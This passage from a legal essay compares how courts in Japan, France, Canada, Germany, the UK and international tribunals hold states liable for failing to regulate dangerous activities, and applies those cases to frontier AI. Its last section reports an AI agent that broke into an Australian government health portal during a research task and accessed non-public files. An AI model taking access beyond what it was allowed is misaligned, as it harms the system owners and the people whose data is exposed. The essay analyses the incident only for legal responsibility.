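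The bill also puts more checks on acting in an emergency than on failing to act. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a dangerous model, the developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and the Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days. If a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary did nothing, the bill would not require a published explanation or give the people at risk a way to challenge the decision. Requiring the Secretary to explain such decisions to Congress would be a modest addition.

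### Whether a legislature owes victims a substitute

Legislatures have sometimes replaced a right to sue with another form of protection. Workers' compensation laws took away most employees' claims against their employers but gave them payments without proof of fault. The Supreme Court upheld New York's version in *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), but doubted whether a state could abolish such claims without providing an adequate substitute. In 1978 it again left open whether a substitute is required, when it upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents partly because Congress had promised to help victims if damages exceeded the cap.

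Some state constitutions limit the legislature's power to take away the right to sue. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Kluger v. White* (1973) that the legislature cannot abolish an established right to sue without providing a reasonable alternative, unless it shows an overpowering public necessity and no other way of meeting it. But a state court cannot apply that rule to a federal shield, because valid federal law overrides state constitutions.

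The argument for a substitute resembles the reasoning in La Fleurette. If a shield for AI developers benefits the whole country by helping the industry grow, it is unfair to make the few people the industry injures pay for that benefit. Compensation would also make the cost of the shield visible in the budget, where voters could judge it. Since lawmakers are personally immune, victims may have only the protection that the statute itself gives them.

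Opponents reply that nobody owns a rule of tort law. Courts and legislatures change these rules constantly, and a duty to compensate everyone who might have won under the old ones would make reform very expensive. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the family of a 15-year-old girl murdered by a parolee challenged a state law that gave officials immunity for parole decisions. The Supreme Court upheld the immunity, reasoning that states may design their tort law as they choose unless the result is wholly arbitrary or irrational. Congress could probably meet this low standard by citing innovation or national security.

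The reply is strong as constitutional law, but it doesn't show that removing a claim without a substitute is fair. A shield's fairness depends largely on who is left for the victim to sue. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would protect AI developers when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish information about the products. An injured patient could still sue a careless doctor. A shield against claims over third-party misuse would often leave only a criminal whom the victim cannot find, so the case for a substitute is much stronger there.

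The FRONTIER Act's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the 2005 statute that shields makers of emergency vaccines and other countermeasures. Congress paired that shield with a compensation programme for people who suffer serious injuries, but the verifier provisions contain no equivalent.

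## Courts that have made regulators pay, and courts that have refused

In the United States, someone who sues over a regulator's failure to act usually has to show that officials broke a definite rule. Courts in Japan and France have made the state pay without proof of such a breach, based on what officials knew, what they could have done and how long they waited. Canadian, German and British courts have mostly rejected such claims about government policy or financial supervision.

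### Japan: Minamata and Fukushima

Japan's State Redress Act requires the state to compensate people whom public employees unlawfully harm, deliberately or negligently, while exercising public authority. Regulators can usually choose whether to use their powers, but the Supreme Court treats a failure to use them as unlawful if it goes beyond permissible limits and is "extremely unreasonable" in the circumstances, given the purpose of the law that created the power. ELAW's *2001 (Ju) 1760* summarises an April 2004 decision in which the court held the state liable to coal miners with lung disease because a minister had not enforced safety rules against dust.

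Six months later it applied the test to Minamata disease. The Chisso company's chemical factory had discharged methyl mercury into the sea at Minamata, and people who ate the local fish suffered severe brain damage. *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*, a case note in a Waseda University law bulletin, sets out what officials knew. A factory doctor reported the illness in May 1956. By January 1957 there were 54 known patients, 17 of whom had died, and officials had provisionally blamed the fish. In 1958 the health ministry said that the poison probably came from a factory in the city, but the industry ministry wanted it to avoid a firm statement until someone had identified the substance. In 1959 the industry ministry told Chisso orally to block a drainage route and install a treatment plant quickly, but issued no binding order.

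Two water pollution laws allowed such an order, but only after officials had designated the polluted waters and set a quality standard for them, which they had not done. The Supreme Court held that they should have done both by the end of November 1959. By then they could have recognised that an organic mercury compound from the factory was very probably the cause, and they had the means to measure mercury in its wastewater. The minister could then have issued the order in December, so the state was liable for harm from January 1960 onwards.

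The court also held Kumamoto Prefecture liable for not using its fishing regulations. The regulations' immediate purpose was to protect fish stocks, but the judges thought they ultimately protected the health of people who ate the fish. An American court applying the public duty doctrine might well have said that such regulations gave individual consumers no rights.

The victims had sued in 1982 and lost in the trial court in 1994, and the other groups suing the government accepted a political settlement. *Japanese government indicted* (Down To Earth, 2004) puts the award at about $650,000 for 37 victims. *Top court holds state to account for Minamata* (The Japan Times, 2004) reports that this was the Supreme Court's first ruling on the government's responsibility for the disease.

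The Japanese state won the case over the Fukushima nuclear accident. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors overheated and released radioactive material. Residents argued that the industry minister should have ordered the operator, TEPCO, to protect the plant. An official assessment in 2002 had put the chance of a large, tsunami-producing earthquake along the Japan Trench at about 20 per cent within 30 years. In 2008 a TEPCO affiliate used that assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the southeast edge of the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO took no immediate precautions and asked a civil engineering society to study the assessment further.

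The Sendai High Court found the state liable in 2020. The residents had named specific precautions, and the court presumed that these would have worked because the state had not shown otherwise. In June 2022 the Supreme Court reversed by three votes to one. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) never reaches the question whether the minister's inaction was extremely unreasonable. The majority asked only what would have happened if the minister had acted, and reasoned in four steps:

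1. Before 2011, Japanese nuclear plants relied on keeping the sea off the site, with a seawall if necessary. Experts did not generally think that a wall was inadequate.
2. If the minister had ordered protection, TEPCO would probably have built a wall designed for the 2008 estimate, in which water came over the southeast side and stood up to 2.6 metres deep near the main buildings.
3. The real earthquake was far larger than the one in the assessment. Water also came in from the east, and reached a depth of about 5.5 metres.
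4. The wall would probably not have kept it out, so a similar accident might well have happened anyway.

Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the result, also asked whether the plant would have failed without the wall if the earthquake had been only as large as predicted. He went through the reactors one at a time and concluded that it probably would not have, partly by luck, because unit 4's fuel was in a storage pool that day and unit 3 was drawing its power through unit 2. On his analysis, the wall would not have stopped the actual wave.

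Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He read the law as requiring the minister to act promptly on the latest science to prevent even extremely rare disasters, and he thought the precautions could have included watertight buildings.

The justices disagreed about which precautions a court may assume a diligent regulator would have ordered. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, in the majority, replied that experts had not seriously proposed protecting plants in this way before 2011, so a judge who relied on such measures would be using hindsight. But this reasoning favours regulators in an industry with low standards, because a court will not assume that a regulator would have demanded a safeguard nobody had discussed. The Minamata victims had an easier argument, because the mercury came from a known factory and an order to stop discharging it would have worked.

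Kanno thought that TEPCO and the state had both been far too slow. He also wrote that the state should bear the greatest share of responsibility for relieving the victims, whether or not it had been negligent, because the whole nation had promoted nuclear power. He based this duty on the idea that everyone who benefits should share the losses, and thought the State Redress Act did not cover it. The ruling left TEPCO alone responsible for just over ¥1.4 billion in damages in the four lawsuits, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

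### France: Mediator and chlordecone

French administrative courts make the state pay for harm caused by a "fault", which can be an unlawful decision or an unjustified failure to act. For most regulators an ordinary fault is enough, so the claimant does not have to show a fault as serious as the Japanese test requires.

The drug Mediator, which the company Servier sold from 1976, was approved for some patients with diabetes or high blood fats, but many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. It damaged heart valves and could cause dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs, yet it stayed on the French market until 2009. In November 2016 the Conseil d'État upheld a ruling that the state had been at fault since July 1999, because by then officials had enough information about the risks to suspend the drug. Servier's misconduct could reduce the state's share of the damages but did not excuse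 the state's delay. In a separate criminal case in 2021, a Paris court fined the medicines agency €303,000 for its part in the disaster.

The case over chlordecone, an insecticide, was harder because most of the people who sued were not yet ill. Banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used chlordecone against a weevil from 1972 to 1993, and it persists in soil, water and food. About 1,290 people asked for €15,000 each for the anxiety of living with the contamination. They lost in 2022, but in March 2025 the Cour administrative d'appel de Paris (2025) found that the state had committed a series of faults.

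A government committee rejected the product in 1969 because it was toxic and accumulated in the body, but the minister allowed its temporary sale in February 1972. The appeal judges accepted this original permit because scientists did not yet know that the chemical would spread so widely or that long exposure to low doses could harm people, and because it seemed less toxic than the pesticide it replaced.

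Officials wrongly kept permitting chlordecone as evidence of its dangers grew. They renewed its permit in 1974 and 1976 without the results of the banana residue tests they had requested. In 1975 workers at an American factory that made the chemical developed severe neurological illness, and the United States banned it two years later. By 1980 French scientists had reported pollution around the plantations, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed chlordecone as a possible human carcinogen. In 1981 the minister relied on the old file to permit the same formula under two new brand names, after the legal time limit on temporary permits had passed. Growers could use one of the brands until September 1993, three years after a general order had banned the chemical on bananas.

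The state also waited until 2002 to organise a general collection of leftover stocks, and it warned the population more than a decade late. The agriculture ministry had lost many of the committee records on the approvals. The court ruled that this loss was also a fault, but awarded no compensation for it because it had not directly caused anyone's anxiety.

Only a few claimants benefited from these findings. Claimants had to produce personal evidence of strong exposure, such as a blood or soil test, and show a high risk of a serious disease scientifically linked to chlordecone. Living on the islands for a year, drinking the tap water and eating local food was not enough. For men, the disease had to be prostate cancer or its return. Women had to be pregnant or planning a pregnancy, because the recognised risks were a shorter pregnancy and certain disorders in the child. Claimants did not have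 to prove psychological symptoms, but they could not claim for fear of an illness they already had.

Most of the men who succeeded because of their blood results received €5,000, and those who feared the return of a prostate cancer received €10,000. Another man lived within 100 metres of farmland, in an area where bananas covered over 30 per cent of the farmland, and his father had had prostate cancer that spread. He got nothing because he produced no blood test. Yet the court cited evidence that 98 per cent of the chemical leaves the body within two or three years, so a test taken in 2022 is weak evidence of what someone ate in 1985.

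The government told the Assemblée nationale that a total of 11 people had won compensation. The government has appealed to the Conseil d'État, saying that it wants a clear ruling on the conditions for compensation and does not dispute its share of responsibility. In June 2026 parliament passed a law recognising that share. Deleurence (2026), in *Scandale du chlordécone*, noted that the law makes compensation an aim, not an obligation. Officials have a year to work out the terms, according to Guadeloupe La 1ère's *Chlordécone en Guadeloupe et en Martinique* (2026). The state has not withdrawn its appeal, and William, a deputy from Martinique, accused it in *Sur le désistement de l'État suite à l'entrée en vigueur* of contesting what it also recognises.

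Ten days after the law, an appeal court upheld the dismissal of the criminal case. JSS's *Le chlordécone, un scandale sanitaire aux maigres réponses judiciaires* (November 2026) still described the affair as a legal dead end.

### Canada: the government that promoted low-tar cigarettes

A Canadian tobacco case is the closest a top court has come to deciding whether a government is liable for encouraging a harmful product. Federal officials had advised smokers who would not quit to switch to low-tar cigarettes, and the government had developed tobacco strains for those cigarettes. British Columbia sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, and consumers brought a class action over "light" cigarettes. The companies denied wrongdoing and, as McCarthy Tétrault's *The Elusiveness of a Workable Test* explains, brought third-party claims against the federal government, arguing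 that if they had misled smokers, Canada had too.

In *R. v. Imperial Tobacco* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed these claims before trial, assuming that the companies' allegations were true. It first considered whether the government owed anyone a duty of care. *R. v. Imperial Tobacco Ltd*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, explains that a public body's relationship with a claimant can be close enough for a duty because of the statute it acts under or its dealings with that claimant. Officials had addressed smokers only as members of the public, so the government owed smokers no duty. Officials had worked directly with the companies, which was enough for a provisional duty.

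The government still won, because the court does not allow negligence claims over "core" policy, meaning decisions to follow a course of action for social, economic or political reasons. The immunity applies if those decisions are "neither irrational nor taken in bad faith" (quoted in JURIST's *Canada Supreme Court rules against tobacco industry in two major cases*, 2011). The advice on low-tar cigarettes qualified because it came from the highest level of government and grew out of concern for public health. The same reasoning protected the development of the tobacco strains, according to York University's *R v Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd* (2011).

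The companies also made other arguments. Tobacco Control Laws' *R. v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd., et al* lists the rulings against them, including that Canada was not a "supplier" under consumer law because it had not promoted the cigarettes for commercial purposes. It also lists a ruling that regulating the industry did not imply a promise to cover its losses. The consumer law ruling leaves some room for a claim against a government that promotes a product to profit from its sales.

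The cigarette companies sued Canada, but the ruling on duty suggests that people harmed by the cigarettes would have done worse if they had sued. A government that recommends a product to the public may owe no legal duty to any individual who follows its advice.

The court had found the existing distinction between policy and its execution hard to apply and had looked for a better one, as Daly notes in *The Policy/Operational Distinction in Canadian Tort Law*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault complained that the result was even less predictable.

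The court gave clearer guidance in *Nelson v. Marchi* (2021). After heavy snow in January 2015, the city of Nelson, in British Columbia, cleared its downtown parking spaces and left a continuous bank of snow along the kerb. Taryn Marchi parked, tried to cross it and badly injured her leg. The city said that it had followed its snow-clearing policy. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the immunity and ordered a new trial. It told judges to consider four things:

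- how senior the decision-maker was, and how closely they worked with elected leaders
- whether they deliberated about the issue, perhaps with public debate
- whether the decision was about allocating a budget or only about day-to-day spending
- whether it rested on value judgments or on technical standards that a court can assess.

The supervisor in Nelson had little authority to change the policy, and nobody had weighed the benefits of leaving gaps in the snow. The Canadian court looked at how the city had actually made the decision, whereas American courts that follow *Gaubert* would ask only whether a decision of that type could involve policy.

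These factors would probably protect a head of government's decision to support the frontier AI industry. They would give much less protection to a technician who misread a model's test results, if the tests had definite criteria.

### Germany and the United Kingdom: supervisors with statutory protection

Legislatures have often given financial supervisors more protection from liability than other regulators, because a failed bank can leave thousands of people with losses. Even the Conseil d'État, which holds medicines regulators liable for ordinary fault, holds banking supervisors liable only for gross fault.

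German law makes the state liable when an official breaches a duty owed to the claimant and not just to the public. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice held that banking supervision existed partly to protect depositors, who could therefore sue. Parliament responded in 1984 by declaring that the supervisor acted only in the public interest. A similar clause now covers BaFin, the financial regulator.

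Wirecard shareholders lost their lawsuits against BaFin because of the clause. Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. In 2019 BaFin had temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and had filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists who reported on its accounts. The Frankfurt courts ruled against the shareholders, and the Federal Court of Justice turned down an appeal in January 2024. German courts make an exception for abuse of office, but they found none here.

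An earlier case shows how a claimant can get round this protection. When a German bank failed in the 1990s, Peter Paul and other depositors sued the state for poor supervision and for implementing an EU directive on deposit insurance too late. They recovered what the insurance would have paid, about €20,000 each, under the *Francovich* rule. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle them to damages for poor supervision, so they got nothing more.

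In Britain, a 1987 statute protected the Bank of England from damages for its banking supervision unless it had acted in bad faith. The Bank had licensed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which closed in July 1991 after a huge fraud. More than 6,000 depositors, including Three Rivers District Council, sued the Bank of England for misfeasance in public office, a tort that covers deliberate abuse of power.

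In *Three Rivers v. Bank of England* (2000), the House of Lords explained that an official can commit misfeasance in public office either by using a power in order to injure someone or by acting unlawfully, knowing that the act is unlawful and will probably harm the claimant or a group the claimant belongs to. Recklessness can replace knowledge, but only if the official saw the risk and did not care, so an official who honestly but foolishly believed that all would be well is not liable. A deliberate decision not to act can also amount to misfeasance, and the depositors suing the Bank did not have to show that officials had thought of them individually.

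In 2001 the House of Lords let the case go to trial by three votes to two. The depositors' side abandoned it in November 2005, after 256 days in court, without proving that any Bank official had been dishonest. Claimants rarely find evidence of what an official privately believed, and the search can be expensive, as this case shows. Britain's present financial regulators have similar protection, with exceptions for bad faith and for breaches of human rights.

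### Knowledge, power and time

Wherever courts examined a regulator's inaction in detail, they asked whether officials knew of the danger, had the power to reduce it, and had time to use that power. Human-rights courts ask similar questions.

Courts differ most in how they treat what officials knew. Japanese judges ask what officials could have recognised, so a ministry cannot escape liability by avoiding an awkward conclusion. French judges compare a decision with the science of its day, and treat a missing test as a reason not to approve. Under *Three Rivers*, courts consider only what officials actually believed, so ignorance is a good defence.

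Japan's industry ministry had told Chisso to clean up its wastewater, but the state was still liable because the ministry could have issued an order and did not. Under the Japanese test, a government would be in a similar position if it asked a developer to fix a dangerous AI model but did not use its power to stop the model's release. If it had no such power, the claim would fail.

Claimants can win even when the original permission was reasonable, if the regulator then took too long to act. In the Minamata, Mediator and chlordecone cases, the courts identified a point after which delay was no longer acceptable, and people harmed before that point recovered nothing from the state for the delay. The first victims therefore bear the burden of early uncertainty, although their injuries often provide the evidence of the danger.

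Proof of all three facts may still not be enough. The Fukushima residents lost on the question of whether a seawall would have prevented the disaster, and Wirecard's investors lost because of a clause saying that BaFin acts only in the public interest. Causation is easier to prove in New Zealand, where courts hold councils liable for careless building consents, because an inspector who spots a defect can make the builder correct it.

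## State responsibility in human rights and international law

A person who cannot win against a regulator in a national court may still be able to take the state to an international one. The 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, have accepted the European Convention on Human Rights. People can complain to the European Court of Human Rights once they have tried the courts at home. General international law covers disputes in which one government complains that another let a company harm its territory or people. A state cannot use its own immunity rules to excuse a breach of either body of law, so the discretionary-function exception would be no defence.

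### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

In 1988 Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house without permission beside a municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. Experts told a local court in May 1991 that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion of methane from the rotting waste. Istanbul's city council tried to have the experts' report set aside, and in August 1992 it opposed the district mayor's attempt to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, causing a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine members of Öneryıldız's family, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*.

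A criminal court gave two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70. The administrative courts took almost five years to award Öneryıldız roughly €2,300, which the authorities never paid.

In November 2004, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey in *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, holding that the right to life obliges a state to protect people from any dangerous activity, "whether public or not". The state must have rules that "govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". These rules must fit the particular danger, make operators take practical precautions, and include a way of finding mistakes. People at risk are also entitled to information about the danger. When officials know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life, they must take whatever practical steps are necessary to prevent it.

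Turkey argued that slums and waste were matters of policy and resources, and that Öneryıldız had chosen to live there illegally. The judges accepted that they should not set Istanbul's housing policy, but noted that the authorities had let the family stay, taxed them and provided them with services. A gas-extraction system would have dealt with the danger without excessive cost.

An American court might have allowed part of this claim, because Turkish regulations expressly required a system for releasing the gas. But the Strasbourg judges also faulted Turkey for having no coherent system of supervision, and the discretionary-function exception would almost certainly have barred a claim over that failure in the United States.

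The court awarded Öneryıldız and his three surviving sons €146,500, plus $2,000 for funerals and their legal costs. The family had asked for $800,000 for their suffering alone. The court also found Turkey's criminal proceedings inadequate because the trial dealt only with negligence in office, not with responsibility for the deaths. If officials fully realise that people may die and still do not use their powers, the state may have to prosecute them as well as pay the families.

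### What the state must do and how much choice it keeps

The tip was a public facility, but later cases have applied the same state duty to harm caused by private businesses and even by criminals. The European Court of Human Rights' *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned a foundry in a residential area. The court told Italy to make the plant's environmental impact compatible with its surroundings or possibly move it, and left the government free to compel the company by law or negotiate with it.

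In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights went further, because nobody had licensed the activity. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents had dumped, buried and burned waste around Naples and Caserta, an area of 2.9 million people. Officials had known of the dumping since at least 1988. In 1997 an informer described it to a parliamentary commission, but the state kept his evidence secret until 2013. Italy adopted its first general measure against the problem in December 2013.

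The court found a risk to life because the residents had lived for years in places that the state itself had listed as affected by the pollution. It did not require proof that the pollution had made any of them ill, although Italy argued that they had not provided it. Doubt about the effect on a particular person did not remove the state's duty, because that duty included investigating the danger. Otherwise a government could escape responsibility by not investigating. This test is much easier for claimants to meet than the French court's test for chlordecone claims, which required personal evidence of exposure and a link to a specific disease.

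States usually have a wide "margin of appreciation", meaning latitude to choose how to protect people. The court asks whether officials studied the risk, acted in good time, weighed the competing interests and let those affected see the results. It does not normally require a particular safeguard.

The margin can be narrower when the dispute is about the aim itself. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court gave Switzerland little latitude over whether to set adequate targets, but a lot over how to meet them. It then looked for a timetable towards carbon neutrality, intermediate targets, evidence of compliance, regular updating and timely action. Swiss law had required emissions to fall 20 per cent below 1990 levels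 by 2020, but the country had cut them by about 11 per cent. It also had no binding targets for 2025 to 2030. The court found that these failures breached the right to private and family life.

The association did not ask for damages and received €80,000 for its costs. The court rejected the individual complaints of four women because it did not think heatwaves had affected them severely enough. In *Cannavacciuolo*, by contrast, the associations lacked standing because the judges confined the KlimaSeniorinnen exception to climate change. A group worried about AI would probably need to find members threatened by a specific danger.

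Compensation is often a smaller part of what victims win than the changes a court orders a government to make. The European Court of Human Rights gave Italy two years from the end of April 2025 to produce a strategy, an independent monitoring body and a public information platform, and postponed its decision on damages. Governments represented in the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervise compliance.

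People can seldom use the European Convention on Human Rights against a foreign government. Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States’ Positive Obligations*, notes that the European Court of Human Rights rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, in which young people in Portugal sued Portugal and 32 other states over climate change. The court found that the other 32 states did not have jurisdiction over them under the Convention. Someone in Lisbon could complain that Portugal had failed to regulate an American AI model, but could not use the Convention against the United States, which has never joined it.

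### Attribution and due diligence

Under general international law, a private company's acts do not normally count as the state's. The UN's International Law Commission listed the main exceptions in 2001. A state is responsible for its own officials, for bodies exercising governmental authority, for people who act on its instructions or under its control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. Courts use the term "attribution" for the question of whether conduct counts as the state's.

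In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that financing, training and arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not in itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. Subsidising an AI company or buying its models would fall far short of effective control.

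Granting a licence is the state's own act, and so is failing to supervise the company that holds it. In both cases the state owes due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm from activities under its jurisdiction or control. A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog describes it as an obligation of conduct, which means that a state can fulfil it even if the harm occurs.

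Two cases show how state responsibility applies to private activities that a government has permitted. Uruguay authorised a Finnish company to build a pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina. In 2010 the ICJ declared that Uruguay had breached their treaty by not notifying Argentina first, but it found no proof that the mill had caused unlawful pollution and awarded no compensation. A year later an international tribunal advised that a state sponsoring a company to mine the deep seabed must pass suitable laws and supervise the company. A state that has done so does not have to pay for damage the company causes, even if the company cannot pay.

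### Licences and subsidies in the climate opinion

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The opinion covers governments that promote an industry as well as those that license one. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* quotes it as saying that a state's failure to take proper steps to protect the climate "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". The court's examples include "the granting of fossil fuel exploration licences" and subsidies for fossil fuels.

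The American Society of International Law points out that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its obligations, not the emission itself. Granting a licence is therefore unlawful only if it falls below the standard of care the state owed. A University of Auckland paper on the opinion describes that standard as "stringent" for the climate.

A state that breaches its duty must end the breach, which the International Court of Justice said may mean revoking the administrative or legislative measures that caused it. This obligation applies even if nobody has yet suffered harm. Compensation is harder to get, because the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The court accepted that the exact amount is often uncertain and allowed lump-sum compensation in exceptional cases.

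The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change is authoritative guidance but is not binding, as Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) explains. Part of it rests on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) describes this as significant because the United States had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement.

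### Space objects: paying without fault

The 1972 Space Liability Convention is stricter than any of these rules. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable, so the victim's government does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Fault matters only for damage elsewhere, such as a collision in orbit.

A launching state is one that launches a space object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The state from which a private rocket takes off is therefore liable for the damage it causes, and when several states qualify, the victim's government can claim full compensation from any of them. National law determines how a state then divides that sum with the launch company. A separate 1967 treaty obliges states to authorise and continually supervise private space activities, so the government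 that pays also decides whether to permit the launch.

The main test came from Cosmos 954, a Soviet government satellite with a nuclear reactor, which broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canadian and American teams searched for the debris until October. Canada claimed only the extra cost of the search, leaving out expenses such as salaries it would have paid anyway.

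| Phase of the search, 1978 | Canada's total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Both phases | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

The Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million without admitting liability, just under half of Canada's claim and about 21 per cent of what Canada had spent.

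Under strict liability, Canada did not have to prove that the Soviet Union had been careless, but other points were still open to dispute. The Convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property, and it was debatable whether cleaning up a wilderness qualified. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use. If negotiations fail, either side can demand a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

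The Convention also does not cover the launching state's own nationals. A foreigner injured by falling debris can therefore be in a better position than a citizen, who has to rely on domestic law.

Strict liability suits falling debris because the people underneath cannot protect themselves and have no access to the engineers' files. The same is true of people abroad who are harmed by an AI system. But the cause would be harder to trace, since a model's user may have contributed to the harm. Much of the loss might also be purely financial. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) thinks national liability systems are increasingly inadequate for AI harm that crosses borders, but questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Tran also expects rivalry between states over AI to obstruct a binding treaty.

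### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

Some lawyers argue that no new treaty is necessary, because existing law already obliges states to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the case for the most extreme danger, human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows the probability, but it is not zero.
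2. Under the precautionary principle, states should not postpone preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain.
3. That principle is a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity as well as to the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from dangers that private parties create.

If all four are true, states must regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction. Druzin and colleagues add that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, do not directly address that risk.

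*Öneryıldız* and *Cannavacciuolo* support the fourth premise well, at least in Europe. The third is legally the most doubtful, because courts and scholars still disagree about the legal status of precaution. The tribunal that advised on seabed mining in 2011 saw only a trend towards making it customary law, and that was in an environmental case.

One objection to the first premise is that the risk is too speculative to create a legal duty. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. A survey of opinion is weaker evidence than there was in Campania, which had cancer figures and about a thousand illegal dumps. The European Court of Human Rights did not require Campania's residents to prove the precise effects of the danger, but everyone accepted that the danger was real, whereas the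 danger of extinction from AI is itself disputed.

But their reasoning about investigation still helps. A government that does not test frontier models cannot fairly use its ignorance of what they can do as an excuse. This uncertainty therefore weakens the case for a duty to stop AI development much more than the case for a duty to study the models, watch for warning signs and keep the legal power to intervene.

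Enforcement is also weak. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Compensation would be pointless after an extinction, so the law would have to prevent one, and national courts are the most likely place for that. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights when it upheld an order requiring the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. American courts have no similar treaty right to enforce, so this route is unavailable in the country with the leading developers.

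The lack of an agreed standard may be the most serious difficulty. The Strasbourg judges could hold Switzerland to a timetable because states had agreed on a temperature goal and scientists had calculated roughly what it required. Governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable or which safeguards would be enough. A court could decide that having no rules was a breach, but it would struggle to say which rules were adequate.

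### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the nearest thing to a common legal standard. Druzin and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and in 2025 it had not yet met that threshold.

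Even in force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would not settle what standard governments must meet. Its principles are deliberately general, and it does not mention extinction. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose other measures for the rest of the private sector, and they need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It creates no court to hear complaints. In a dispute, it would probably be most useful as evidence of what a careful government does, such as requiring developers to assess risks and considering bans on uses the government thinks incompatible with human rights.

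### An AI agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal while working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*). It accessed public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal, which belongs to the country's public health insurance system (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Officials were angry that the company took months to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised it in a speech at the UN and complained to Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

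If Australia sought to hold the United States responsible, it could not attribute the break-in itself to the American government, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that officials directed the agent or approved of what it did.

Australia would have to argue that Washington failed to exercise due diligence, and it has some evidence. By June, American officials were worried enough about frontier models' hacking abilities to write an executive order about them. The order against Anthropic's models that month showed that the government had the power to intervene. But the United States already had criminal laws against hacking, and officials may not have foreseen that an agent would break into a system during ordinary research. Australia has a stronger complaint about the months of silence. A government that knew its companies' models could hack might reasonably have required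 them to warn foreign victims promptly, but in June the federal government was still designing a voluntary scheme.

The harm may also be too small, because the duty concerns significant harm and Albanese called the direct effects minor. States also disagree about whether the rule, which grew out of pollution cases, covers intrusions into computer systems. Even a successful claim would probably bring only an apology and a promise to prevent a recurrence, and Australia could not take it to the ICJ without American consent.

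A treaty modelled on the Space Liability Convention would make the United States liable however diligent it had been, because the agent came from a company under its jurisdiction. But if the treaty used the 1972 definition of damage, Australia would have to show injury or damage to property, and copied files alone would not count. Australia might try to recover the cost of its investigation, as Canada did with its search for debris from the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, but it would face the same argument about whether such spending qualifies as damage.

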